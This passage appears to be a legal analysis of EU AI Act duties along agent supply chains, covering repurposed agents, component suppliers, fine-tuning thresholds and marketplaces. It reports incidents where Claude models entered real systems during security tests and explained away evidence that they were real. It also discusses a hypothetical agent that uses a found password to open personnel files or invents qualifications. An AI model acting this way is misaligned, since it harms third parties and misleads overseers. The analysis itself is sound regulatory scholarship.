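The first vendor's update could do harm. Suppose an 80-year-old who would have scored 12% before the update now scores 7%, and the alarm treats anyone above 10% as high-risk. The new score is more accurate, but the alarm's vendor chose the 10% threshold by studying patients with the old scores, which would have put her above it. Her alarm is now less sensitive, so staff learn later that her blood pressure is falling. The anaesthesia adviser may also treat her less cautiously, and the bed planner may suggest an early discharge because the alarm system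 has underestimated her risk.

Article 25 does not move any duties here, because the first vendor's update is probably not a substantial modification and nobody else has changed anything.

The alarm's vendor is best placed to prevent this harm. It built a product that depends on another company's score, and should have expected that score to change. Article 72(2) also requires providers to analyse interactions with other AI systems where relevant. The vendor could make the alarm check whether incoming scores still resemble the ones it was validated on, and switch to the most sensitive setting if they don't. The score's vendor could help by announcing its updates, if it knows who relies on the score.

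Only the hospital, however, can see all four systems at work. Nugteren would divide responsibility according to what each party can see. Model developers would document what they know about how their models interact with others and state what they have not tested. System providers and deployers would be mainly responsible for testing in their own settings. The hospital would therefore have to test the whole chain after every update. A large hospital might manage this, but a small clinic probably could not.

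The Commission's draft classification guidelines might make the hospital the provider of the combination. According to the law firm Freshfields, the draft requires providers to assess several AI systems as a whole if their joint outputs materially influence an individual decision. But Nugteren reads the draft as covering only combinations that serve a single high-risk purpose, and it is unclear whether anaesthesia, alarms and bed planning have one purpose or several.

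This kind of harm can occur even when no component is faulty. In the "Flash Crash" of May 2010, which Nugteren cites as a precedent, a single sell order set off a chain of reactions among trading algorithms. These reactions temporarily wiped out nearly $1 trillion of market value within minutes, although no individual system malfunctioned. It can also be hard to work out afterwards what went wrong. Nugteren cites a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which the best AI method identified the agent responsible for a group's failure in only 53.5% of cases, and the exact step in 14.2%.

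### When Claude models entered real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during security exercises of a kind Anthropic runs before releasing a model. An outside partner had built the exercises. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

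The models acted outside the simulated setting of their task, but Anthropic found that they kept trying to solve the exercise, had no further goals and did not hide what they had done. It still judged their conduct misaligned because they acted recklessly and tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real. One model stopped when it realised its mistake. Another recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but its pre-release checks had not revealed how severe the problem was. The evaluation group METR has agreed to investigate independently.

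Nobody here would count as a new provider under the tests. Nobody gave the models a new purpose, and hacking exercises are not a listed high-risk use. The partner's faulty set-up changed only the models' surroundings, and there was no conformity assessment to compare a modification against.

The Act may not apply to the exercises. Schnurr explains that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(57) defines such testing as testing outside a laboratory or simulation to gather data and check the system's conformity. The exercises reached the real world by accident, and nobody intended to gather data there, so the exemption probably still covers them.

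A test by the UK's AI Security Institute is harder to classify. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the institute deliberately gave a Claude model internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. If an EU company ran such a test, it would look much more like testing in real-world conditions, although its aim might still not be to check conformity with the Act. Schnurr points out that the Act offers a regulated route for real-world tests of high-risk systems but apparently none for general-purpose models. A developer that carefully tests its model on the open internet may therefore face more legal uncertainty than one that mistakenly lets its model reach the internet. Other laws, such as those against breaking into computers, apply in either case.

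### Is a misaligned plan "misuse"?

Suppose a high-risk agent does something similar after it goes on sale. An employer asks the recruitment assistant to confirm an applicant's work history. The assistant finds a password in an old email, uses it to open a former employer's personnel files and reports that the dates are correct. The employer has used the assistant exactly as the small firm intended.

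Under Article 3(13), foreseeable misuse results from human behaviour or interaction with other systems. On a narrow reading, this does not cover the assistant's plan. Nobody used the assistant to break into anything, and the plan came from the model's training, which is neither human behaviour during use nor another system. The narrow reading also fits the concept's origin in machinery law.

A wide reading covers the plan because an agent that works through tools is always interacting with other systems, and the break-in would have been impossible without the personnel system. The drafting history gives this reading some support. The Commission's original proposal referred only to "other systems", and Parliament's text added "including other AI systems" (both as reproduced by Digital Policy Alert). The final Act kept the addition, so lawmakers evidently thought about misuse that begins with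 a machine. The same result also follows more simply, because giving an agent a vague task and too much access is foreseeable human behaviour.

The wide reading works if the harm depends on what the agent encounters, such as a stray password or an open internet connection. It is strained if the fault lies entirely within the agent. For example, an assistant can invent a candidate's qualifications to finish its work sooner without involving another system. The words that Parliament added do not help in that case, because they also concern systems outside the agent.

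Such conduct is therefore better treated as a robustness defect. Article 15(4), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to be resilient to "errors, faults or inconsistencies" within the system or its environment. This requirement applies even if no misuser can be found. Treating the conduct as a defect also puts the focus on the provider's design, whereas "misuse" suggests that a customer ignored the instructions.

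One objection is that the assistant that broke into the personnel files did not fail in robustness, because it achieved its purpose. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, interpret robustness as resilience against disruptions of performance, and the Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose. But an intended purpose includes the conditions of use, and no recruitment firm intends its product to use other people's passwords to check references.

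Gardhouse and Oueslati raise the other objection. They find robustness a more promising standard for agents than accuracy, but think the Act treats it too narrowly, as technical redundancy. The Act's examples are backup and fail-safe plans. A backup server keeps an agent running when the first server fails, but it doesn't stop the agent from carrying out a bad plan. These are only examples, though, and the technical standards could add others, such as tests of whether an agent stops when it finds a password it has no right to use.

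For high-risk systems, the choice of label matters less than it seems, because Article 9 also covers foreseeable risks from using a system *as intended*. The small firm must therefore consider what its assistant might do during a proper reference check. After the 2026 disclosures, it could hardly argue that nobody knew agents might enter systems without permission. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) mentions that OpenAI had also reported models breaking out of a test environment.

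These provisions do not apply to the ordinary office agent, which is not high-risk. If it entered the same personnel files, only the model's developer would have duties under the Act to prevent such conduct, and only if the model has systemic risk. Even those duties are uncertain when harm arises solely from interaction between agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati note that the Code of Practice acknowledges such risks but does not make clear whether model developers are responsible for them.

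## What does the original developer still owe after the agent has changed hands?

When the small firm turns the office agent into a recruitment assistant, the developer stops being the provider of that specific system. Because of the repurposing, it must usually still help the firm comply with the high-risk rules for that one product. The developer also keeps all its duties for the model inside the assistant, which apply whatever customers do with the agent.

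### The hand-over

The 2024 version of Article 25(2) required the original provider to cooperate closely with the new one and to supply the necessary information, reasonably expected technical access and other assistance. Schnurr, who wrote about that version, found it unclear which documents a new provider could ask for, what kind of access was reasonable and how far trade secrets limited either.

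The 2026 amendment keeps the general duty and adds a list. Under the text adopted by the European Parliament and Council of the EU, the original provider's help includes, where relevant:

- "technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance" with Article 16, which sets out the duties of a high-risk provider;
- information about "known limitations and failure modes";
- "targeted technical access, including for testing and validation".

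For the recruitment assistant, the documentation might describe how the office agent plans its steps, reads attachments and logs its actions. The known failures might include mixing up the columns of a two-column CV. The firm might also need a test account to run a thousand invented job applications through a version of the agent that doesn't change, and inspect each step. The word "targeted" suggests that the firm can't demand everything the developer has, such as a copy of the model.

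The documentation may be the hardest to supply, because a developer whose agent was not high-risk never had to write it. "Making available" suggests that the developer hands over existing documents, but "sufficient to assess compliance" suggests that it must also write any that are missing. A sensible reading is that the developer must describe the parts it built, since nobody else can, while the firm assesses how the whole assistant treats job applications.

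The second item covers only *known* limitations, so a developer that has done little testing has few to disclose. It is also unclear from the list whether the developer must pass on faults it discovers after the hand-over. It probably must, because the general duty covers any information the firm needs to meet its obligations, and those obligations continue for as long as the firm sells the assistant.

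The developer may not know that anyone needs its help. Schnurr finds no direct duty for a company to tell the original provider that it has repurposed a system. The company must enter the assistant in the EU database of high-risk systems, but the developer would have to look for it there. In practice the company will have to ask the developer for help, and Article 25(2) doesn't set a deadline or a price for the answer.

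The developer could face a large fine for refusing to help. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that parliamentary officials provisionally agreed in March 2026 to make breaches of the cooperation duties punishable. The adopted text lets the AI Office fine companies under its supervision for infringing any provision that applies to them. The developer of the office agent is one of these companies and could presumably face the usual maximum fine. But Article 25 belongs to the high-risk rules, which apply to recruitment only from 2 December 2027. Until then, the firm can ask for this help but has no right to it under the Act.

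### A developer that has forbidden the change

The duty to help does not apply if the original provider has "clearly specified" that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. In the 2024 text, this exception referred only to the obligation to hand over documentation, which left room to argue that the provider still owed technical access or other help. The 2026 text closes this gap by also referring to the duty to cooperate.

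The exception is still carelessly drafted. It sets aside all of paragraph 2, including the sentence that ends the original provider's role. On a literal reading, a developer that forbids high-risk use would remain a provider of the recruitment assistant, while one that permits it would not. Lawmakers cannot have meant this, since the rest of the exception refers only to cooperation and documents.

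In the running example, the developer's sales material describes a narrow purpose but does not forbid changing it, so the developer owes the small firm its help. The developer could have avoided this duty by explicitly forbidding such changes in its instructions and contracts, although Schnurr points out that it is unclear what form the restriction must take, where it must appear, and whether the developer must back it up with technical safeguards.

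There is a reasonable case for the exception, because without it every maker of general office software could have to support customers in a heavily regulated field it never wanted to enter, including some who had breached its terms. But the exception doesn't help job applicants, because it leaves the firm with the same duties and less information. A better rule would let the developer refuse to provide test accounts and tailored documents but still require it to disclose serious limitations it already knows about, which would take little effort.

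### Suppliers of components

Under Article 25(4), anyone who supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process that becomes part of a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information, access and other help the provider needs. Lawmakers added "AI model" to the list in 2026. The duty binds both sides, so a small provider that never asks for an agreement is also in breach.

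If the firm had built its assistant on a bare model, it would have to rely on Article 25(4) instead of Article 25(2). Article 25(4) would also apply to a company that sold the firm a separate program for reading scanned CVs. DATUREX's *Recital 88* page, which reproduces the Act's explanation of the rule, also mentions suppliers involved in training, retraining and testing models.

Suppose the developer has clearly forbidden high-risk use of its office agent, and the small firm puts it to such use anyway. Article 25(2) then doesn't require the developer to help the firm. But the agent is now a component of a high-risk system, and Article 25(4) has no exception for suppliers that forbid high-risk use, so it seems to require the developer to agree in writing to provide much the same help. Schnurr considers the relationship between the two provisions unresolved.

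The wording favours the firm that repurposed the agent. Article 25(4) has an exception for open-source suppliers, but lawmakers did not add one for suppliers that forbid high-risk use when they amended Articles 25(2) and 25(4) in 2026. The main argument for the developer is that the exception in Article 25(2) would achieve almost nothing if Article 25(4) still applied, since nearly every repurposed agent is also a component of the new system. Recital 85 gives the developer a little support, because its call for providers of general-purpose systems to cooperate with high-risk providers applies only where the Act does not provide otherwise.

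The developer probably has the better argument if it really did not agree to supply its agent for recruitment. Its argument is much weaker if it forbids recruitment in its terms but knowingly keeps selling to recruitment firms. Adding "AI model" also gives the firm a new argument. The developer's prohibition concerns "its AI system", so the firm could claim a written agreement on the model even if it cannot claim one on the agent.

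Agents also create a practical problem because they choose some of their suppliers while they work. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, gives the example of an agent that calls an online search engine. The search company may not know that its results feed a high-risk system, and the agent's provider would struggle to get it to sign a written agreement. Such services are often free but seldom open-source, so the existing exception usually does not cover them. Schnurr leaves open whether they might be exempt. If they are not, the recruitment assistant could put its provider in breach by looking up an applicant's former employer.

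Information can also get lost between companies. Schnurr points out that the seller of a system built on another company's model, such as Microsoft's Copilot, which uses OpenAI's GPT models, may not have full information about that model. A firm that rents a model through a cloud service may have a contract with the cloud company but none with the model's developer.

The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. Such terms would help a small firm more than just a right to negotiate, because a small firm will rarely persuade a large developer to rewrite a standard contract. But Schnurr warns that suppliers might refuse to serve high-risk customers if the duties look uncertain or excessive. A refusal could be worse for a small firm than incomplete documentation.

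### Duties that stay with the model

Article 53 applies to everyone who supplies a general-purpose model on the EU market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model developer must prepare documentation for the authorities and a separate set for companies that build on the model. It must also have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content.

The developer must give builders the documentation meant for them without waiting for a request. It covers the model's intended tasks and acceptable uses, its architecture and its input and output formats, the tools and infrastructure needed to integrate it, and the type and origin of its training and testing data. It should enable builders to understand what the model can and cannot do. But it doesn't have to include the developer's evaluation results, which are required only in the documentation for the authorities,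 which the AI Office can request. The small firm may therefore learn the maximum length of document the model can read without learning how often the model misreads documents.

Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk, a class that probably includes the models behind most leading agents. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

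These duties last until the model is no longer used. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as the same model from the start of its main training run, through all later development by its developer, until its use ends. The small firm's instructions and product description do not change this.

The duty to report serious incidents can apply even after someone else has repurposed the agent. Under the guidelines, a serious incident includes a model malfunction that *indirectly* leads to a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights. If a fault in a systemic-risk model caused the recruitment assistant to reject applicants of one ethnic group, the model's developer would have to report the incident, even though it is not the assistant's provider. The developer would first have to learn of the incident, and the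 firm may be the only company that can tell it.

Keeping these duties with the developer makes sense because some risks are easier to reduce once in the model than separately in every agent that uses it. Gardhouse and colleagues make this argument, giving the example of a model revealing sensitive training data. Other risks depend on the finished agent, so the division of duties works only if information passes between the model and agent levels. The Act's rules on this exchange are much less detailed than its rules for each level.

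### What the Code of Practice asks about agents

Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires open-ended tests when developers test models with systemic risk as agents. A developer might, for example, let the model pursue a goal over a long series of actions. The Code's list of risk sources also includes several that matter mainly for agents, such as learning during use, coordination failures, and collusion with other AI systems.

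The developer must use the assessment to decide whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, or is likely to become unacceptable, the developer must restrict or withhold the model, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Safeguards can include further training, limits on who gets access and, as they become available, safeguards specific to agents. Outside evaluators have an important role, and the developer must also consider incident reports and user feedback after release.

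This could benefit the small firm indirectly. If a developer finds that its model will enter systems without permission while completing a task, it should reduce this tendency before anyone builds a recruitment assistant on the model. But because the Code covers only large-scale harm, a developer can follow it carefully without checking whether its model ranks applicants fairly.

Recital 41 of the 2026 amendments rules out any presumption that a developer who complies with the Code meets the Act's requirements, contrary to what Gardhouse and colleagues say. According to the Commission's guidelines, the benefit of signing is that the Commission focuses on whether the developer follows the Code. Developers who don't sign have to explain how they comply with the Act by other means and can expect more requests for information.

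### Open-source models and agents

The Act treats free and open-source releases more leniently, but the exceptions differ from one provision to another.

| Provision | What open-source developers escape | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Article 2(12), on AI systems | The whole Act | Not if the system is high-risk, prohibited or subject to the transparency rules |
| Article 25(4), on component suppliers | The written agreement | Not for general-purpose models |
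| Article 53, on models | Documentation for authorities and for builders | Not for models with systemic risk; copyright policy and training summary still required |
| Article 55, on systemic risk | Nothing | |

In Osborne Clarke's consolidated text, the open-source exception in Article 2(12) does not apply to systems covered by the Act's transparency rules. Those rules cover systems that interact directly with people or generate text, so they probably cover an office agent that writes emails. An open-source agent of this kind would therefore stay within the Act, and its developer could owe the hand-over under Article 25(2), which has no separate open-source exception.

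Under the Commission's guidelines, a model counts as open-source only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and redistribute it, and its developer publishes its weights (the numbers produced by training) and information about its architecture and use. A licence does not qualify if it limits use to research or requires large companies to obtain separate permission. The developer may forbid uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights, provided the restriction is proportionate. The developer may also sell optional support, but charging for access disqualifies the model.

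A builder that uses an exempt model still gets some information, because the published material must cover the model's capabilities, its limitations and the technical means of integrating it. But Article 25(4) is a poor fit for open models. Read literally, it requires a developer that puts a general-purpose model online for free download to have a written agreement with every high-risk provider that uses the model, including providers the developer has never heard of. The licence could perhaps serve as that agreement if it came with adequate documentation.

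### When fine-tuning creates a new model provider

Suppose the small firm, which has so far left the model unchanged, now fine-tunes it, training it further on past job applications and recruiters' decisions. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) lists fine-tuners and integrators as separate actors in the supply chain. A firm that does both could in principle become the provider of a model as well as of a system.

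The Act doesn't specify how much someone must change a model to become its provider. Under the Commission's guidelines, whoever modifies a model becomes its provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. This approach draws on the Blue Guide's idea that an important change can create a new product. The guidelines' indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third as much computation as training the original model.

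Developers often keep that number secret. If the modifier doesn't know it and can't estimate it, the guidelines instead use a third of one of the Commission's existing thresholds. That is about 3.3×10²⁴ operations (a third of 10²⁵) for a model with systemic risk, and about 3.3×10²² (a third of 10²³) for other general-purpose models.

Suppose the developer trained its model with 3×10²⁵ operations, which puts the line at 10²⁵. The guidelines give a formula for estimating the training operations of many language models:

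C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training material. The formula strictly applies only to models that use all their parameters on every token. For a model that uses only some of them at a time, counting only the active parameters gives a reasonable estimate.

If the model has 100 billion active parameters and the firm fine-tunes it on a billion tokens, or about a million CVs of a thousand tokens each, the fine-tuning takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹, or 6 × 10²⁰, operations. The line of 10²⁵ is more than 16,000 times higher, and the fallback figure is more than 5,000 times higher. To reach 10²⁵, the firm would need about 17 trillion tokens, nearly as many as the 18 trillion used to train one of the complete language models in the guidelines' annex.

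The firm might also use the model to write artificial CVs for training. For systemic-risk models, the guidelines count the operations used to generate such private data, including any examples the firm throws away. Producing a token takes roughly a third as many operations as training on one, so ten billion artificial tokens would add about 2×10²¹ operations. The total would still be nearly 4,000 times too small.

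Almost no company that fine-tunes a leading model will therefore become its provider. According to the Commission's FAQ, the threshold is intentionally high so that the vast majority of developers can build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden. The guidelines add that a modification above the threshold probably changes the model significantly and uses a lot of new data, and that the original developer could not reasonably foresee its effect on systemic risk. The Commission acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may cross the threshold at present, but expects the number to grow as companies spend more on adapting models.

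A relative threshold also treats large and small models alike. Training on the same million CVs takes more operations on a large model than on a small one, so modifiers of large models would reach a fixed threshold with less data.

The criterion is weak because it measures only how much training someone did, and a short fine-tune can considerably change how a model behaves. CERRE (2025), the think tank that published Schnurr's papers, warned that such a threshold may soon become "a poor proxy for risk" as fine-tuning, specialised smaller models and distillation improve. Distillation trains a small model on the outputs of a large one, and the guidelines do not count the operations that trained the large one. The Commission planned to review the compute threshold in 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

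The guidelines leave some room for a stricter approach, because the one-third figure is only indicative and the underlying test is whether the change is significant. An authority could argue that a small fine-tune significantly changes a model's systemic risk if it removes the model's resistance to helping with cyberattacks. The FAQ makes this argument harder because it presents the one-third figure as the condition itself, though neither document is binding.

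If a company crosses the threshold, its documentation, copyright policy and training summary need to cover only the modification. But if the original model had systemic risk, the modified one is presumed to have it too, and the company must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties. A small firm could hardly do this, which is another argument for setting the threshold high.

If a modification falls below the threshold, the original developer remains the model's provider. The Commission's reasoning implies that the developer should be able to foresee the effects of these smaller modifications, at least in outline, and include them in its systemic risk assessment. This is more reasonable when customers fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can inspect the training data and refuse the job. The guidelines even suggest that the developer might then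 count as the modifier, because it controls the weights. If people download the model and modify it themselves, the developer may never learn what they changed.

The small firm is the provider of the recruitment assistant no matter how much it fine-tunes the model, if at all, so the threshold does not exempt it from the rules on AI *systems*. Fine-tuning adds to its work, because it can no longer argue that the data governance rules cover only its testing data.

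### What the small firm can demand

In the running example, one company made both the office agent and the model, so the firm can send most of its requests to that developer. But the developer owes each kind of help for a different reason, and could refuse some of it in some circumstances.

| What the firm needs | Who owes it | When the firm may not get it |
|---|---|---|
| Documents on how the office agent works, its known failures and a way to test it | The developer, as original provider of the agent (Article 25(2)) | If the developer has clearly forbidden changing the agent into a high-risk system |
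| A written agreement on continuing help, for example notice before the model changes | The developer and other suppliers of components (Article 25(4)) | If an open-source exception applies; unclear if the developer has forbidden the change |
| Documentation of the model | The developer, as model provider (Article 53) | If the model is open-source and has no systemic risk |
| Results of the developer's systemic-risk tests | Nobody owes them to the firm | Unless the developer publishes or agrees to share them |

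By December 2026, the firm has a right only to the model documentation, and a developer that put its model on the market before 2 August 2025 doesn't have to provide even that until August 2027. A company that builds a system on someone else's model can complain to the AI Office if the model provider breaks its duties, but it must give reasons and specific information. A quick fine is unlikely, because the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when voluntary compliance fails, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

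The firm would do better to negotiate before it chooses an agent, while it can still go to another developer. It could ask for written permission to use the agent in recruitment, a list of known failures, a test account, and several weeks' notice before the developer replaces the model. If the developer refuses permission, the firm will know that it may have to carry out the conformity assessment without the developer's help.

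## What must a marketplace check before and after it lists an agent?

In the running example, the employer finds the recruitment assistant on an agent marketplace and knows nothing about the small firm that made it. The marketplace deals with both, so it could easily have asked the firm for proof of a conformity assessment. Whether it had to ask depends on its role under the AI Act. The Act's operators are providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Marketplaces are not a separate category, so a marketplace has operator duties only if its activities fit one of these roles.

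### Host, distributor, importer or provider

If the marketplace only displays the firm's description and links to the firm's website, where the employer signs the contract and sets up the assistant, then the marketplace is a host. It stores information for the firm and probably has no role under the AI Act.

A distributor is anyone in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, who supplies an AI system on the EU market in the course of business, even free of charge. A marketplace that sells the employer a licence and delivers the software fits this definition well. Its status is less clear if it takes a commission but the firm runs the assistant on its own servers. The marketplace could then argue that it only hosts the listing. The General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR) gives this argument some support because it defines distributors and providers of online marketplaces separately,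 so running a marketplace does not seem to count as distribution in itself. The most sensible test is probably whether the customer gets the agent, or access to it, from the marketplace.

A marketplace established in the EU is an importer if it is the first to supply the EU market with a system that bears the name of a non-EU company. If an American builder sells directly to European customers through the marketplace, the builder is the first supplier and there may be no importer. The business association Dansk Erhverv complains about the same gap for physical goods in its *Nordic paper on e commerce from 3. countries* (2025). It argues that because the law does not treat marketplaces as responsible operators, the consumer becomes the importer and no company under EU jurisdiction is responsible for the product. The gap is smaller for high-risk AI, because the AI Act requires non-EU providers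 to appoint a representative in the EU.

The marketplace becomes the provider if it sells the recruitment assistant under its own brand, for instance as part of a "hiring suite", because the assistant is already high-risk. The marketplace would not become the provider just by running the assistant on its own servers, if the small firm's name stayed on it. A marketplace could also become a provider by accident. If it promotes a general office agent as one of the "best agents for screening CVs" even though the developer has excluded recruitment, it has arguably given the agent a new, high-risk purpose. An automatic search result for "CV" probably would not be enough, since nobody at the marketplace has recommended the agent for that use.

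Many catalogues offer skills instead of complete agents. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), a skill is typically a folder with a file of written instructions, sometimes with scripts and reference documents. An agent loads the instructions when it needs them. A skill can't infer anything on its own, so it is probably not an AI system. A catalogue that offers only skills is so probably not a distributor under the Act. Yet installing a skill for ranking job applicants can turn an employer's office agent into a high-risk system.

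### What a distributor has to check

According to the European Union's *Article 24* page, before a distributor supplies a high-risk system, it must verify that the system bears the CE marking and comes with a copy of the EU declaration of conformity and instructions for use. The distributor must also verify that the provider has given its name and address and has a quality management system, and that any importer has identified itself.

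These checks concern paperwork, so the marketplace doesn't have to test how the assistant scores applicants. But it must not supply a system if information it has gives it reason to think the system breaks the requirements. Marketplaces have a lot of such information, including customer reviews. If three employers report in reviews that the assistant rejects everyone over fifty, the marketplace can hardly rely on the CE marking alone.

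A distributor that has already supplied a faulty system must correct, withdraw or recall it, or ensure that the provider or another operator does so. If the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the distributor must immediately inform the provider or importer and the authorities. Distributors must also ensure, "where applicable", that storage and transport do not make a system non-compliant. For software, this could sensibly mean delivering the version the provider assessed, unaltered.

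A practical weakness of Article 24 is that it covers only high-risk systems. If the small firm doesn't realise that it is a provider, its listing will have no CE marking, but neither will the listing of a harmless calendar agent. The marketplace can tell them apart only by reading what each agent is for. That is easy when the description mentions scoring applicants, but much harder when the firm offers help with "any task".

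These duties apply to recruitment agents from 2 December 2027. Until then, a marketplace's main duties come from laws that apply to all kinds of online platforms.

### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries, protects hosts from liability under certain conditions, and the AI Act leaves that protection in place. Under Article 6 of the text published by the Council of the EU, a host is not liable for what its users store if it does not know that the content is illegal and removes it quickly once it finds out. Article 8 rules out any general duty to monitor. A marketplace can voluntarily search for illegal listings in good faith without losing the Article 6 protection, but if it finds one, it must remove it quickly to stay protected.

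Under the DSA, "illegal content" includes information about selling products or services in breach of EU law. Once the high-risk rules apply, a listing for a recruitment agent that has not had a conformity assessment would probably be illegal content, and anyone, including a rejected applicant, could report it to the marketplace. According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), the new toy safety rules explicitly treat offers of non-compliant toys as illegal content. The AI Act has no such clause, but the DSA's definition seems wide enough without one.

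Articles 30 to 32 demand more of platforms on which consumers can conclude contracts with traders. Before a trader can offer anything to consumers in the EU, the platform must obtain:

- the trader's name, address, telephone number and email address;
- a copy of an identity document, or an electronic equivalent;
- payment account details and any trade register number;
- a declaration that the trader will offer only products or services that comply with EU law.

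The platform must make its best efforts to check that this information is reliable, and must show buyers the contact details, register number and declaration. It must also provide space for compliance markings and make reasonable efforts to run random checks of official databases for products or services that authorities have identified as illegal. If it learns that a trader has sold something illegal, it must tell consumers who bought it in the previous six months. If it lacks contact details for those consumers, it must publish the information on its site.

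These articles cover both products and services, so they apply to a paid consumer agent whichever it is. They don't apply to small platforms, which are those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets. Some skill catalogues may well qualify. *The Digital Services Act*, a page from Ireland's consumer protection authority, the CCPC, confirms the exemption. The CCPC enforces the articles against platforms with their main EU headquarters in Ireland. Hobbyists who give skills away also fall outside the rules if they are not acting as traders.

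### The General Product Safety Regulation

The GPSR adds deadlines and recall duties. Article 22 requires an online marketplace to register with Safety Gate, the EU's alert system for dangerous products, and to name one contact point for authorities and one for consumers. If an authority orders the marketplace to remove an offer of a dangerous product, disable access to the offer or add a warning, the marketplace must act within two working days. It has three working days to process a safety notice from anyone else.

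Each listing must have room for the manufacturer's name and address, a responsible person in the EU if the manufacturer is outside the EU, a picture and any safety warnings. After a warning, the marketplace must suspend traders who frequently offer non-compliant products. In a recall, it must directly notify every affected consumer who bought the product through its site. It must also tell the authorities about dangerous products it knows were on offer, and about accidents that caused harm or a serious risk.

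Article 22 of the GPSR has no exemption for small marketplaces. It still applies when more specific EU safety legislation covers a product, although most of the GPSR's duties for manufacturers do not. But it protects only consumers' health and safety, and it applies to an agent only if stand-alone software counts as a product, which is uncertain.

| Rules | Consumer agent, for example one that identifies mushrooms | Recruitment assistant sold only to employers | Free skill from a hobbyist |
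|---|---|---|---|
| DSA rules for hosts | Apply | Apply | Apply |
| DSA Articles 30 to 32 | Apply if a trader sells it and the platform is not small | Do not apply | Probably do not apply |
| GPSR Article 22 | Doubtful | Does not apply | Doubtful |
| AI Act Article 24 | Applies only if the agent is high-risk | Applies from December 2027 if the marketplace is a distributor | Probably does not apply |

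Neither set of consumer rules therefore applies to the recruitment assistant. However, the AI Act extends the EU's general market surveillance rules to AI systems. Once someone has found a problem, an authority could require a website to remove the offer if the assistant posed a serious risk and nothing else would work.

### How skill catalogues work

ClawHub, SkillsMP and skills.sh are catalogues of skills. According to *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, authors upload packages or link to code repositories that contain them, and users search the catalogue and install what they choose. ClawHub, the community registry for the OpenClaw agent framework, also displays each skill's version history, download count, stars and a summary of security scans. These details help a cautious user, but none would show that a skill is for a high-risk purpose.

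*SkillSieve* (2026), a paper on detecting malicious skills, describes ClawHub as a registry with few barriers to publishing and counts 49,592 skills from roughly 16,800 publisher accounts. At first ClawHub had no automated scanning, no signatures to prove where a skill came from and no audit of the software that skills rely on, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills.

Permissions are a bigger problem than the number of publishers. In March 2026, *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* found that an installed skill ran with the same privileges as the person operating the agent. A skill for summarising spreadsheets could therefore access everything its user could. Nearly every skill had more access than it needed, even if its author was honest. The installation process also could not verify that the files were the ones the author had published. If a comparable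 store sold high-risk agents as a distributor, it would struggle to show that it had delivered the version that was assessed.

Removing a skill from a catalogue doesn't remove it from users' computers. OpenClaw copies an installed skill into the user's workspace, where it keeps working even after it is delisted. A marketplace can switch off an agent for everybody if it runs the agent on its own servers, but a marketplace that offers downloads can only warn the users it can identify.

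### What the audits found

Researchers and security companies have audited these catalogues, with results that differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

| Audit | What it examined | What it found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alex and Yomtov, cited in *SkillSieve* | 2,857 skills | 341 malicious skills | 11.9% |
| Cisco, March 2026, cited in *SKILLLITE* | ClawHub | More than 800 malicious skills | About 20% |
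| A study cited in *SKILLLITE* | 98,380 skills from public registries | 157 skills with confirmed malicious behaviour | 0.16% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, cited in *SkillSieve* | A separate collection | Critical security issues | 13.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, cited in *SkillSieve* | A separate collection | Vulnerabilities of any kind | 26.1% |

Much of the difference comes from one campaign, ClawHavoc, which accounted for 335 of the 341 malicious skills that Alex and Yomtov found. Only six of the other 2,522 skills were malicious, or about 0.2%, which is close to the largest study's result. Cisco's figure, which *SKILLLITE* (2026) reports, concerns the same campaign. It implies a registry of about 4,000 skills, and the same 800 skills would be only 1.6% of the 49,592 that *SkillSieve* counted.

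The last two audits in the table counted security weaknesses, which an honest author can create by mistake. *SoK* gives a malicious share of 36.8% for ClawHub, which is much higher than the other figures and hard to reconcile with them. It may include skills that were merely insecure.

The low figures are the best guide to how common malicious authors are. The high ones show how quickly one group can fill a catalogue that lets almost anyone publish, so the usual share of malicious skills is a poor measure of what a marketplace needs to prevent. Limiting how many skills a new account can publish, or checking who is behind the account, might have done more against ClawHavoc than carefully reviewing each skill.

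None of this would have caught the recruitment assistant, which contains nothing malicious and could pass every security scan. Its faults are that nobody has assessed it for bias and that it sends rejections without approval. A marketplace would find these faults only by asking what the assistant is for and what it can do.

### Should marketplaces have to do more?

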